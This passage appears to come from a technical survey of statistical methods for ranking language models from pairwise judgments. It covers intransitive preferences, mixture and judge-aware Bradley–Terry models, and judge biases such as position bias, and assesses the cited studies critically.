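*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers had GPT-4-Turbo judge every pair of 20 models, with the answers shown in both orders, and used each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20 percent of the models held the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61 percent of positions. Sampling noise can also swap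 closely matched models, so not every change of rank is due to intransitivity.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, verdicts on individual instructions were intransitive 4.0 percent of the time for three models of clearly different strength and 8.5 percent for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 percent regardless of which models were compared, close to the 25 percent expected from random verdicts. Position bias causes some of this intransitivity, but GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its verdicts.

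After averaging over all instructions, Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models, but they did find a milder effect that they call soft non-transitivity. GPT-4-Turbo won 50 percent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, so Bradley–Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. It won 72 percent. Despite the name, these three shares satisfy even the strong condition, so the order is not in doubt, although the Bradley–Terry scale is slightly wrong.

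Their remedy is a round-robin, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley–Terry fit produces the ranking. This raised the length-corrected Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. Of the 190 pairs among the twenty models, the number ranked in the opposite order to Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13. The length correction had a larger effect, since AlpacaEval had 35 such pairs without it. The round-robin also used ten times as many pairs as a star, so some of the improvement may come from the additional data.

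A round-robin doesn't depend on a baseline, but it can still contain cycles. A, B and C tie in a round-robin, and adding a fourth model that beats only one of them would break the three-way tie. To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues also propose matching each new model with opponents of similar strength, about five on a leaderboard of 20. The resulting rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as well as the round-robin rankings did.

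### Several orderings in one model

Majority preferences can also form a cycle when each judge's own preferences are transitive, as the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose that 20 percent of voters rank the models A, B, C, 20 percent rank them B, C, A, 20 percent rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 40 percent toss a coin for each pair. A then gets 60 percent of the vote against B, with 40 percent coming from the two groups that prefer A and 20 percent from the coin tosses. B gets the same share against C, and C against A, which reproduces the worked matrix.

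Such cycles can arise by chance. If three voters rank three items at random, the probability of a cycle is 1 in 18, a figure that *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses in a proof. If they rank 50 items, the chance of at least one cycle is 60 percent or more. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters, and reports cycles among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The test is lenient, because a subject counts if any three of six measures produce a cycle.

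Chawla and colleagues propose that one language model can behave like such an electorate. Their seven models picked the funnier of two jokes and the isotope with the longer half-life, in addition to the car dilemmas and city populations described earlier. Each model saw every pair in both orders under four wordings, with random letters as labels. Two of the wordings assigned the model a role, such as professional comedian.

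#### The test against a single noisy ordering

They first tested whether one ordering plus noise could explain the choices:

1. They sorted the items by Borda score.
2. For every three items in that order, they measured how far p(i, k) fell short of the strong condition, counting it as 0 if there was no shortfall. The average over all triples is the deficit.
3. They fitted a curve that predicts the probability of a choice from the difference in Borda scores. The curve may take any shape as long as it never falls.
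4. They simulated 1,000 datasets of the same size from the curve. If the observed deficit exceeds nearly all the simulated ones, noise around a single order is an unlikely explanation.

The observed deficits were too large in nearly all cases. Mixing different wordings or orders could alone produce this result, so the test was repeated within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. For the 27 listed pairings of model and dataset, all of these tests were significant at the 5 percent level. The typical excess ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092, or about nine percentage points per triple, for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

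Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, but the test only rules out orderings in which the noise is independent and identically distributed across items. If some pairs are easier to tell apart than others, the strong condition can fail even when every majority follows one order.

Human votes show this pattern. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts. They attribute this to near-copies sharing most of their peculiarities, which leaves a voter only a few differences to judge. The test also uses Borda differences in place of score differences. Chawla and colleagues justify this approximation for close scores, but it may be poor where a model almost always makes the same choice.

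#### The mixture model

The proposed alternative is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Each *component* k has its own score for every item, a weight π(k) and a coin-toss rate α(k). To make a choice, the model draws a component according to the weights. It then tosses a fair coin with probability α(k), and otherwise follows that component's scores. The probability of choosing i over j is

P(i, j) = Σ π(k) [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^−(s(i, k) − s(j, k)))], summed over the components.

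The fit allows up to five components. The *effective number* of components accounts for their weights. It is 2 for two equally weighted components but 1.4 for two weighted 0.9 and 0.1.

| Judge | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
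| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

*The fit converged poorly.

The components are easiest to interpret for people's choices in the car dilemmas. One component, with a weight of 59 percent, favors protecting children and pregnant women. Another, with a weight of 26 percent, favors protecting doctors and executives over them. Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which resembles the larger human one (rank correlation 0.68). Neither of Gemma 3 12B's two components resembles either of these human components.

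On factual questions, a model's multiple orderings can't represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver, the 19th-largest US city, 41st in its main component and third in two others with a combined weight of 41 percent. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items.

They also tested the mixture's predictions by hiding all the choices on a fifth of the pairs, fitting the mixture to the rest, and repeating this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for half-lives and car dilemmas. They were small or absent for jokes and cities, even though several models had two or more components there.

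#### Objections to counting orderings

Four of the 29 fits converged poorly, so their component counts are unreliable. On simulated data, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five. Two counts in the table are close to the limit of five, which may mean that a small number of orderings can't describe the choices.

A more serious difficulty is that the earlier test rejected a single noisy ordering in all eight cases where the fit found exactly one component. OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, one of these eight, had one of the largest deficits of all. Something other than multiple orderings must explain the violations in these cases, and it could contribute to the violations in the other cases too. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate multiple orderings from correlated noise.

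The shares may not determine the components if there are too few items. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) covers the case of two groups of users, each with its own Bradley–Terry scale. With n items there are 2n − 1 unknowns, so three items give five unknowns but only three shares. The shares for A, B and C therefore can't determine which orderings produced their cycle. Fifty items provide ample shares, but a good fit doesn't show that the components exist inside the model.

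The data also don't record which choices came from the same component, because the mixture draws a new one for every comparison. A more direct test would present all three pairs of a cyclic triple in one conversation. If the model uses one ordering at a time, the three answers should usually be transitive, even though the pooled shares form a cycle. The order of the questions would have to vary, since a model might also adjust later answers to agree with earlier ones.

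### Removing the cycles

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, treat cycles as errors to be removed. Their method is called PGED, for Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoise. An earlier version, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024), describes how it works:

1. Several judge models compare the same answers. Each preference becomes an arrow from the winner to the loser, with a weight for its strength.
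2. The method adds up the judges' arrows, so that opposite verdicts cancel.
3. It removes the arrows with the smallest total weight that leave no cycle. Finding the exact minimum can take too long, so it uses a fast approximation.
4. It ranks each item by how many others can be reached from it along the remaining arrows.

To rank models, Hu and colleagues remove the cycles for each question and then combine the rankings. They tested this method on 30 models with four judges, using AlpacaEval's own ranking as the correct answer. With the judges pooled, removing the cycles raised the rank correlation from 0.707 to 0.725, averaged over five ways of combining the rankings. For single judges, the gain ranged from less than 0.01 to 0.05. AlpacaEval's ranking is a questionable standard because it comes from a star design, and Xu and colleagues found that such rankings depend on the baseline.

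A proof shows that the method recovers the true order with high probability when there are enough judges. It assumes that a true order without cycles exists and that each judge reverses each preference independently, less than half the time. If the population's preferences are cyclic, there is no such order to recover. Judges that share a bias also violate the independence assumption.

In the worked matrix, the arrows A–B, B–C and C–A each have a net weight of 20 votes, so none is the weakest. If C had won 59 comparisons with A instead of 60, the method would remove C–A and return A, B, C, D. If A had instead won 59 comparisons with B, the method would remove A–B and rank B first and C second, with A and D tied for last because nobody compared them. A single vote can therefore decide whether A comes first or ties for last, and readers could not tell this from the published ranking.

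Removing cycles makes more sense when noise is their likely cause. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare ten Llama 3 70B answers to each question and found at least one cycle on 64 percent of programming questions and 38 percent of mathematics questions. Ten answers form 120 triples, and a judge that must choose between equally good answers will produce some cycles by chance. If the goal is to pick one good answer, breaking those cycles arbitrarily does little harm.

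Another option is to keep the cycles and model them. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) approximates the whole matrix with a few underlying patterns and doesn't require an order. Such a model can predict that C beats A, but it doesn't produce a ranking. On Arena's votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that models with hundreds of extra parameters, including one that allows cycles, improved the prediction of held-out votes by at most 0.02 percent.

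### Testing the scale before publishing a ranking

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, note that researchers rarely check whether a single scale fits, although violations are common. The check is only possible if the comparison graph contains closed loops, which chains and stars do not.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) tests whether a single scale fits the votes overall. It fits scores to a random half of the votes and measures how far the predictions are from the vote shares in the other half. It then simulates votes that do follow a single scale and sets the threshold at the level that only 5 percent of the simulations exceed. Among small groups of the most-compared models on Chatbot Arena, about 10 percent of random splits exceeded the threshold, for both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. With 21 models,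 about 60 percent did. The test kept the two presentation orders of each pair separate, so position bias among voters could account for some of the misfit.

The likelihood-ratio test is simpler but assumes independent votes. Bakshi and colleagues found 1.71 times as much variation in the 2024 Arena votes as independent votes would have, and divided their test statistic by that factor. The same correction would reduce the worked matrix's statistic from 12.1 to 7.1 and raise its p-value from 0.0005 to 0.008.

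If the fit is poor, the next step is to find the pairs responsible. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry scale fits exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. In the worked matrix, the log-odds are 0.41 at each step from A to B to C and back to A, and they sum to 1.22. Xing also finds loops in Chatbot Arena's votes whose sums are too far from zero to be sampling noise.

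On a larger graph, a researcher can compare each pair's direct result with the result implied by the two models' records against shared opponents. Bakshi and colleagues did this for Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. The larger model won 64.7 percent of 7,797 decisive votes, compared with an implied 60.3 percent. Between unrelated models, the direct and implied results agreed closely.

With enough votes, even a trivial misfit becomes statistically significant, so the researcher also needs to check whether it affects the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for related models, no model moved by more than 8 Elo points or three places. Arena's order therefore changes little, but anyone who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one should use the votes from direct comparisons of the two. In the worked matrix, no correction of this kind can separate A, B and C, so the ranking should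 show them as tied and include the three 60–40 results alongside.

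## Judges who disagree

When 60 of 100 voters choose A over B, the other 40 may like B better, or they may want the same things as the majority but have read the answers carelessly. Judges differ in *taste* if they would still choose differently after the most careful comparison, and in *reliability* if they look for the same qualities but one of them recognizes those qualities more often.

| 100 voters | Share for A | Same answer if asked twice |
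|---|---|---|
| 60 always choose A, 40 always choose B | 0.60 | 100% |
| Each chooses A with probability 0.6 | 0.60 | 52% |
| 50 choose A with probability 0.7, 50 toss a coin | 0.60 | 54% |

All three rows have the same pooled share, but each calls for a different response. A leaderboard can reasonably give less weight to voters who choose at random, but doing the same to the 40 who always choose B would discount real preferences.

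### Two electorates with the same matrix

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two electorates with very different preferences over the same six models, here called P to U.

| Electorate | Share of users | Order from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Divided | 60% | P Q R S T U |
| | 40% | U T S R Q P |
| Mixed | 10% each | P Q R U S T |
| | | R Q S U T P |
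| | | R S P U Q T |
| | | P T Q U S R |
| | | Q T S U P R |
| | | P S T U R Q |
| | | P S T U Q R |
| | | Q R T U P S |
| | | Q R T U S P |
| | | P R S U T Q |

In the divided electorate, the larger group prefers the model with the earlier letter in all 15 pairs, so that model always wins by 60 to 40. In the mixed electorate, for each pair, six of the ten groups prefer the model with the earlier letter. The two matrices are identical. With equal votes per pair, Bradley–Terry returns the order P, Q, R, S, T, U for both electorates, with P about 120 Elo points ahead of U.

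Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the best. In the mixed electorate, everyone finds their favorite, which is P for 50 percent, Q for 30 percent and R for 20 percent. In the divided electorate, 40 percent of users find only the three models they like least. U comes last overall in both electorates, but every user in the mixed electorate ranks it fourth, while users in the divided electorate rank it either first or last.

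Two votes from each user would be enough to tell these electorates apart, but pooling the votes loses the record of which ones came from the same user. Everyone who prefers P to Q also prefers T to U in the divided electorate, while only half do in the mixed one.

### A leaderboard that represents minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that a leaderboard should have *local stability*, a property from research on electing committees. A ranking is locally stable if, for every k, at most 1/k of users prefer any given model outside the top k to all k models in it. The threshold is based on the idea that if k places are shared equally, a group larger than 1/k of the users has a claim to one.

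The Bradley–Terry order fails this test in the divided electorate. At k = 3, the limit is 33 percent, but 40 percent of users prefer U to all of P, Q and R. Moving U to second place would fix this, because the top two would then include everyone's favorite. The new order P, U, Q, R, S, T is also locally stable in the mixed electorate, but there it ranks U, everyone's fourth choice, above Q, the favorite of 30 percent. We can't tell from the pairwise shares whether moving U up is an improvement.

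The proposed method therefore asks each user for several comparisons. It builds the list in rounds, each time looking for users poorly served by the models chosen so far and adding models for them. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of models in the list. The mathematical guarantee is weak, because for a full ranking the proven limit on the share of dissatisfied users is about 64/k, which is more than 100 percent for any list shorter than 64 models.

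The stronger evidence comes from simulation. The method chooses each user's comparisons as it goes, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on existing votes. They instead simulated users, each with a ranking of 20 models scattered around the Bradley–Terry ranking for one of Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. When users' rankings stayed close to their category's ranking, the overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability at k = 4 and k = 5. With moderate scatter it did so only at k = 5, and with wide scatter it never did. Two versions of the new method produced stable rankings in every case. One run of the less demanding version used 74,150 simulated users, who made a median of five comparisons each.

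These results depend on assigning each user to one prompt category. A real user may ask for code and then a poem, and prefer a different model for each.

### Personal rankings from a few dozen votes

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) measured disagreement among real voters by computing a separate ranking for each person from 2023 Chatbot Arena votes on 20 models. Of 13,383 users, only 115 had cast at least 25 votes. The researchers correlated each person's ranking with the overall one, using only the models that person had compared.

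| Method | Mean rank correlation | Range | Users below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.43 | −0.32 to 0.90 | 70% |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.04 | −0.55 to 0.75 | 94% |

They conclude that the overall ranking is actively misleading for most users, but noise could produce much of this pattern. Each of the 115 users submitted an average of 59 different prompts. If a user's comparisons were spread evenly, each model would appear in about six of them, and most of the 190 pairs would never be compared. Even under ideal conditions, the difference between two models' scores for one user would have a standard error of about 200 Elo points.

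If all 115 people had identical tastes and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, a ranking from 59 votes would still be expected to correlate at only about 0.6 with the true ranking, and one from 25 votes at about 0.43. These figures are rough because the usual formulas are unreliable for so few votes, but they indicate that differences in taste could account for much less of the disagreement than the raw correlations suggest.

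The near-zero result for Bradley–Terry is even harder to attribute to taste, because Elo ratings computed from the same votes show some agreement with the overall order. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. A simpler explanation is that some models won or lost all of their few comparisons. Such models have no finite Bradley–Terry score, whereas six votes can move an Elo rating only a limited distance.

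Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted personal scores from the topics and writing style of each user's prompts. For Elo, the error was 35 percent lower than if they had predicted the average for every user. This is limited evidence of real differences in taste, because they tested only 18 users and had used the same 18 to choose the predictor's design.

### Rankings by language and task

Grouping voters gives each ranking more data. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, divided 89,193 decisive Arena votes on 52 models by language, language family, task and combinations of these. Including the global ranking, this produced 389 Bradley–Terry rankings. They looked for a small set of rankings that covers most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the losing answer no more than a chosen probability of winning, such as 0.35. Five rankings together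 covered over 96 percent of the votes, compared with 21 percent for the global ranking.

The comparison is less decisive than it sounds because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicts it, whatever the voter's language. For a threshold of 0.35, one algorithm chose rankings based on votes in Thai, on creativity in Dutch, on mathematics in Japanese, on code in Arabic and on specialist knowledge in Romanian. An English speaker's vote can therefore count as covered because a ranking based on Romanian votes happens to predict it.

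Five random orders with large gaps between the models would do about as well. The chance that all five put the losing model ahead is 1 in 32, so they would cover about 97 percent of any set of votes, including coin tosses. Two exactly opposite orders would cover every vote. The 96 percent therefore doesn't establish Moondra and colleagues' claim that voters fall into five groups with different preferences.

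Some groups had as few as 50 votes, and small groups easily produce large gaps by chance. Among Italian votes on creative writing, one model beat a second and a third beat a fourth, but nobody compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fit still ranked all four in a single order. Moondra and colleagues also evaluated the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them.

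Another of their findings is better evidence that language matters. Scores fitted to language groups were much more spread out than scores fitted to random groups of votes, which is convincing if the random groups were equally small. But differences between languages needn't reflect differences in taste. A model may write good English and poor Thai, so Thai and English speakers could apply the same standard and still prefer different models.

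### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Differences in reliability matter most when the judges are language models, because a panel may combine strong and weak ones. In their *Judge-Aware Ranking Framework*, Xu and colleagues add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(judge k chooses i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(k) (s(i) − s(j)))).

The parameter γ(k) measures how strongly judge k responds to a difference in scores. At 0 the judge chooses at random, and at 1 the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. In one panel of eight judges, the fitted values ranged from 0.046 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. If two models' scores are 0.5 apart, the Kimi judge picks the higher-scoring one 85 percent of the time and the DeepSeek judge 51 percent.

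No answer key is needed, because the scores and the judges' parameters can be estimated from each other:

1. Treat all judges as equally reliable and fit ordinary Bradley–Terry scores.
2. For each judge, find the γ that best explains the judge's choices, given those scores. A judge who usually picks the higher-scoring model, especially when the gap is large, gets a high value.
3. Fit the scores again, with each judge's votes weighted in proportion to γ.
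4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Xu and colleagues adjust all the numbers at once instead of in turn, but the logic is the same. They also fix the scale by requiring the γ values to multiply to 1. Without this constraint, one could double every γ and halve every score without changing any predictions.

One test of judge weighting used ten model judges on answers from 20 models in Chatbot Arena. The weights raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. They also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, although its weighted score of 0.728 was nearly tied with Claude-v1's 0.725. In another test, with six weaker and two stronger judges, the weights raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. This result is less persuasive because the reference ranking came from the same weighted method, applied to more data.

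Weighting judges helps mainly when votes are scarce or when unreliable judges saw different pairs from the others. If every judge compares every pair equally often and all of them lean toward the better model, unlimited votes would produce the same ranking with or without weights. The pooled fit, which leaves out the weights, would still misestimate the gaps between the models' scores. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the number of comparisons grew.

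### A panel that shares an error

The method treats agreement with the other judges as a sign of quality. *Who can we trust?* (2026) provides some support for this. It presents a similar model and reports that the model's estimates of judge reliability correlate strongly with independent measures of the judges' performance. But such a model can only find what the judges have in common. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the quantity its model estimates as a preference shared by the panel, and Xu and colleagues warn that γ does not measure objective correctness.

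In a hypothetical panel, four judges compare a model that gives short, correct answers with one that gives long, wrong ones. Three judges prefer long answers and choose them 80 percent of the time. The fourth checks the facts and chooses the correct answers 80 percent of the time. Pooling equal numbers of votes from each judge gives the inaccurate model 65 percent of the vote, or a lead of 108 Elo points. The judge-aware fit doesn't allow a negative γ, so it pushes the fourth judge's γ toward 0 and that judge's votes stop counting. The remaining three judges give the inaccurate model a lead of 241 points, more than double its lead under equal weighting.

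Real panels do share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of m judges is worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1) φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1 percent of those answers were wrong. Independent errors would have made that figure about 0.02 percent.

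Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Estimating reliability from agreement didn't solve it either. Dawid–Skene, a standard method for this, was right on 70.7 percent of the questions, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote. It did slightly better than the majority vote on one of three other datasets and about the same on the other two. One of the three asked for a choice between two answers, as in a preference matrix, and on that dataset the panel was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for its best single member.

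Kohli's results show that the judges are not independent, but not that a ranking based on their votes would be wrong. Errors that favor no particular model can average out over many prompts. The order changes when a shared error consistently helps some models, such as a preference for long answers or for the judge's own text. Some of the errors may also be matters of interpretation, because people disagreed on many of the questions.

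The same weakness affects judges who merely have unusual tastes. A judge-aware model fitted to the divided electorate would treat the 40 percent who rank U first as unreliable and reduce their weight to 0. Asking the same questions again would show that their choices are consistent, but it can't expose an error that all the judges share, since they would repeat the error too. Detecting a shared error requires some questions with known answers or a different kind of judge.

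### The case for one overall ranking

One overall ranking is simple and needs far fewer votes than separate rankings. Ranking 20 models well enough to detect gaps of 50 Elo points takes about 7,200 votes, even under favorable assumptions. A personal ranking of the same quality would need that many votes from one person. Five separate rankings by language or task would need five times as many.

The benefit of a personal ranking may also be small. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, used 128,317 English-language Arena votes to estimate how widely users differ in what they value, such as accuracy, length and formatting. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, for example, but 42 percent of users prefer one without. They then simulated users with these tastes choosing among ten models. For 53 percent of users, the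 best model differed from the average user's best model.

However, giving each user their own best model won only 55 percent of comparisons against giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on average. When the simulation estimated a user's tastes from 40 choices, this fell to 53 percent. Many users have a different favorite, but they don't like it much more than the overall winner. Generating all ten answers and picking the best for each user and prompt won 65 percent, but neither a personal nor a global leaderboard can do that. Fradkin and colleagues may even overstate lasting differences between people, because they treat every vote as coming from a new user, so someone who wants a long answer one day and a short one the next counts as two people with different tastes.

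An overall ranking suits a buyer who must choose one model for a whole company and wants to satisfy the most people. In the divided electorate, that model is P, the favorite of 60 percent and the last choice of everyone else. R would be a compromise, since the larger group ranks it third and the smaller group fourth. Which is better depends on how much each group would lose, which single votes don't show. A buyer whose employees all work in Thai would do better with a ranking based on Thai votes, provided there are several thousand such votes.

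## Biases of the judge

In the hypothetical panel of four judges, three preferred long answers, and more votes from them would only have made the inaccurate model's lead more certain. A *bias* is a systematic shift of this kind, which more votes do not remove. It is the difference between the share that a cell approaches as votes accumulate and the share it would approach if some feature, such as an answer's position or length, had no influence on the judge. With a bias of b and n independent votes, the average squared error of a cell is

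b² + p(1 − p) / n.

Collecting more votes reduces the standard error but not the bias. With a bias of 5 percentage points and a share near 0.5, the two are equal at 100 votes. At 10,000 votes the standard error is half a point but the bias is still 5 points, so a narrow confidence interval surrounds the wrong value.

To measure a judge's bias, researchers need to know what the result would have been without it. This is easy for position, since the order of two answers doesn't affect their quality. People disagree, however, about whether a long or neatly formatted answer deserves its extra votes. For self-preference, researchers use several reference points, and their results depend on which one they choose.

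### What swapping the order cancels

Suppose that a judge decides a fraction h of its comparisons by position alone, and picks whichever option comes first in a fraction f of those. In the remaining comparisons it chooses item i over item j with probability p. The share for i is then

- (1 − h)p + hf when i comes first, and
- (1 − h)p + h(1 − f) when j comes first.

Counterbalancing gives the average of the two:

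0.5 + (1 − h)(p − 0.5).

The fraction f has dropped out, so the position the judge favors no longer matters. But h still pulls every cell toward 0.5. If h is 0.4, a true share of 0.8 becomes 0.68, and C's lead over D in the worked matrix falls from 241 Elo points to 131.

If h is the same for every pair and coverage is complete and even, the gaps between models shrink but their order stays the same. The order is less reliable if the judge relies on position more for some items than for others. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions written by a person and by a language model. Position decided 72 percent of the items when Llama had written the model's description, compared with 26 percent when another model had. Llama picked its own text 83 percent of the time on items where it made the same choice in both orders, but 63 percent of the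 time over all valid answers. Across 27 runs with different judges and texts, position decided between 8 and 84 percent of the items.

A regression with a column for position can undo some of this compression, but it assumes that position shifts the log-odds by a constant amount. With h at 0.4 and a judge whose fallback is always the first option, C's shares against D would be 0.88 and 0.48 in the two orders. The regression would then give C a lead of 166 points, which is closer to 241 than the lead from the simple average but still too small.

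### How often position decides

Position matters most when the options are otherwise similar. In *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) asked 42 models to choose between two ordinary words, such as "cup" and "plate". The study presented 30 pairs in both orders, with and without a short sentence of context, and asked every question ten times. The models chose the first word in 60.4 percent of all 48,316 valid answers, though most of the context sentences hinted at one of the words. Without context, they chose the first word 67.5 percent of the time.

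Testing only one order would have overstated the models' preference for the words listed first. In the original order, the models chose the first word in 75.8 percent of the answers without context. After the swap, they chose those same words 40.7 percent of the time, so the average is 58 percent. Position accounts for about 18 of the 26 points above an even split in the original order, and the words themselves account for about 8.

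Swapping the order of the options does not remove other influences on the choice, such as the preceding text. After a sentence about black coffee, the share of answers choosing "bitter" over "sweet" rose from 10 to almost 100 percent.

This is a company report by one author, and its figures for individual models are less reliable than its averages. Alonso reached the models through a service that sent some requests for the same model to different hosts, and the rate of choosing the first word varied by up to about 8 percentage points between hosts. The report's 95 percent interval for a cell of ten answers, plus or minus 15 points, is only one standard error and should be about twice as wide. The results don't show how often position would determine the choice between two answers of clearly different quality.

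Order had a much smaller effect on a task with real differences between the items. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer. In one task, JEV compared pairs drawn from 1,402 survey answers about how interest rates go up and down, and had to pick the more knowledgeable answer in each pair. Over about 28,000 pairs, swapping the order changed the winner 8.8 percent of the time. Repeating an identical question changed it only 1.4 percent of the time, so chance explains little of the order effect. In another task, on uncertainty about the US debt ceiling, swapping the order changed the winner 8.5 percent of the time.

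Almost all the changes were on pairs where JEV had little confidence in its choice. (It could also declare a tie, so its preferred option sometimes had a probability below 0.5.)

| JEV's probability for its choice | Pairs | Winner changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

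The scores fitted to the two orders correlated at 0.982. They agreed this well because the order mostly affected near-ties and each survey answer appeared in about 40 comparisons.

Even with a correlation this high, the second order can matter when items are close. If the scores on a leaderboard had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, two versions correlated at 0.982 would typically differ by about 19 points per model. That would hardly affect the broad order, but most neighboring models at the top of Arena's ranking are closer together than that.

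JEV also leaned toward the second answer on interest rates but showed almost no position bias on the debt ceiling. Researchers therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one question and use it to correct the results on another.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

Swapping the order also reveals some of a judge's errors. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, uses this to estimate an error rate without knowing any correct answers. The simplest version assumes that the texts have a true order and that the judge gets every comparison wrong with the same probability ε. If the judge sees a pair in both orders, there are three possible results:

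- Both verdicts favor the better text, with probability (1 − ε)².
- Both favor the worse text, with probability ε².
- The verdicts conflict, with probability 2ε(1 − ε).

The method then estimates ε from the resulting ranking:

1. For each pair, a text scores 1 if it wins in both orders and −1 if it loses in both. If the verdicts conflict, both texts score 0.
2. Adding up each text's scores gives a Copeland ranking. With N texts and a perfect judge, the totals would be N − 1, N − 3 and so on, down to 1 − N.
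3. The researcher measures how far the actual totals depart from this sequence, using samples of different sizes.
4. Simulations with different values of ε show which error rate best reproduces those departures.

GPT-4.1 mini's estimated error rate on 100 short poems was 13.0 percent. A version with repeated questions gave error rates of 15.5 percent when the better poem came first and 10.0 percent when it came second, which implies that the model slightly favors the second poem.

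These estimates are too low, judging by Li's data. GPT-4.1 mini gave conflicting verdicts on 39 percent of the pairs. If one poem in each pair is better, every conflict contains exactly one wrong verdict, so at least 19.5 percent of the verdicts were wrong. The estimates are probably low because errors are concentrated on close pairs, as they were for JEV. A text in the middle of the ranking gains from conflicts with slightly better texts and loses from conflicts with slightly worse ones, so its total hardly changes.

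Half the share of conflicting verdicts is a safer figure because it is a lower bound on the error rate even if errors are unevenly distributed. For JEV's task on interest rates, this bound is 4.4 percent. Neither method can detect a consistent bias. A judge that always chose the longer text would never give conflicting verdicts, so both methods would put its error rate at zero.

### Arena's corrections of May 2026

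People also favor answers based on their position. In votes from one-model chats that were converted to comparisons, Arena corrects for the advantage of the left-hand answer and the advantage of models from the company whose model answered the earlier turns. It announced both corrections on May 12, 2026, for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but did not publish the size of either effect.

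The position correction is hard to dispute, but the same-company correction is more debatable. The same-company advantage may arise because a model continues a conversation more smoothly, and so answers better, when the earlier turns resemble its own writing. Visitors may also have chosen a company's model for their chat because they already liked its answers.

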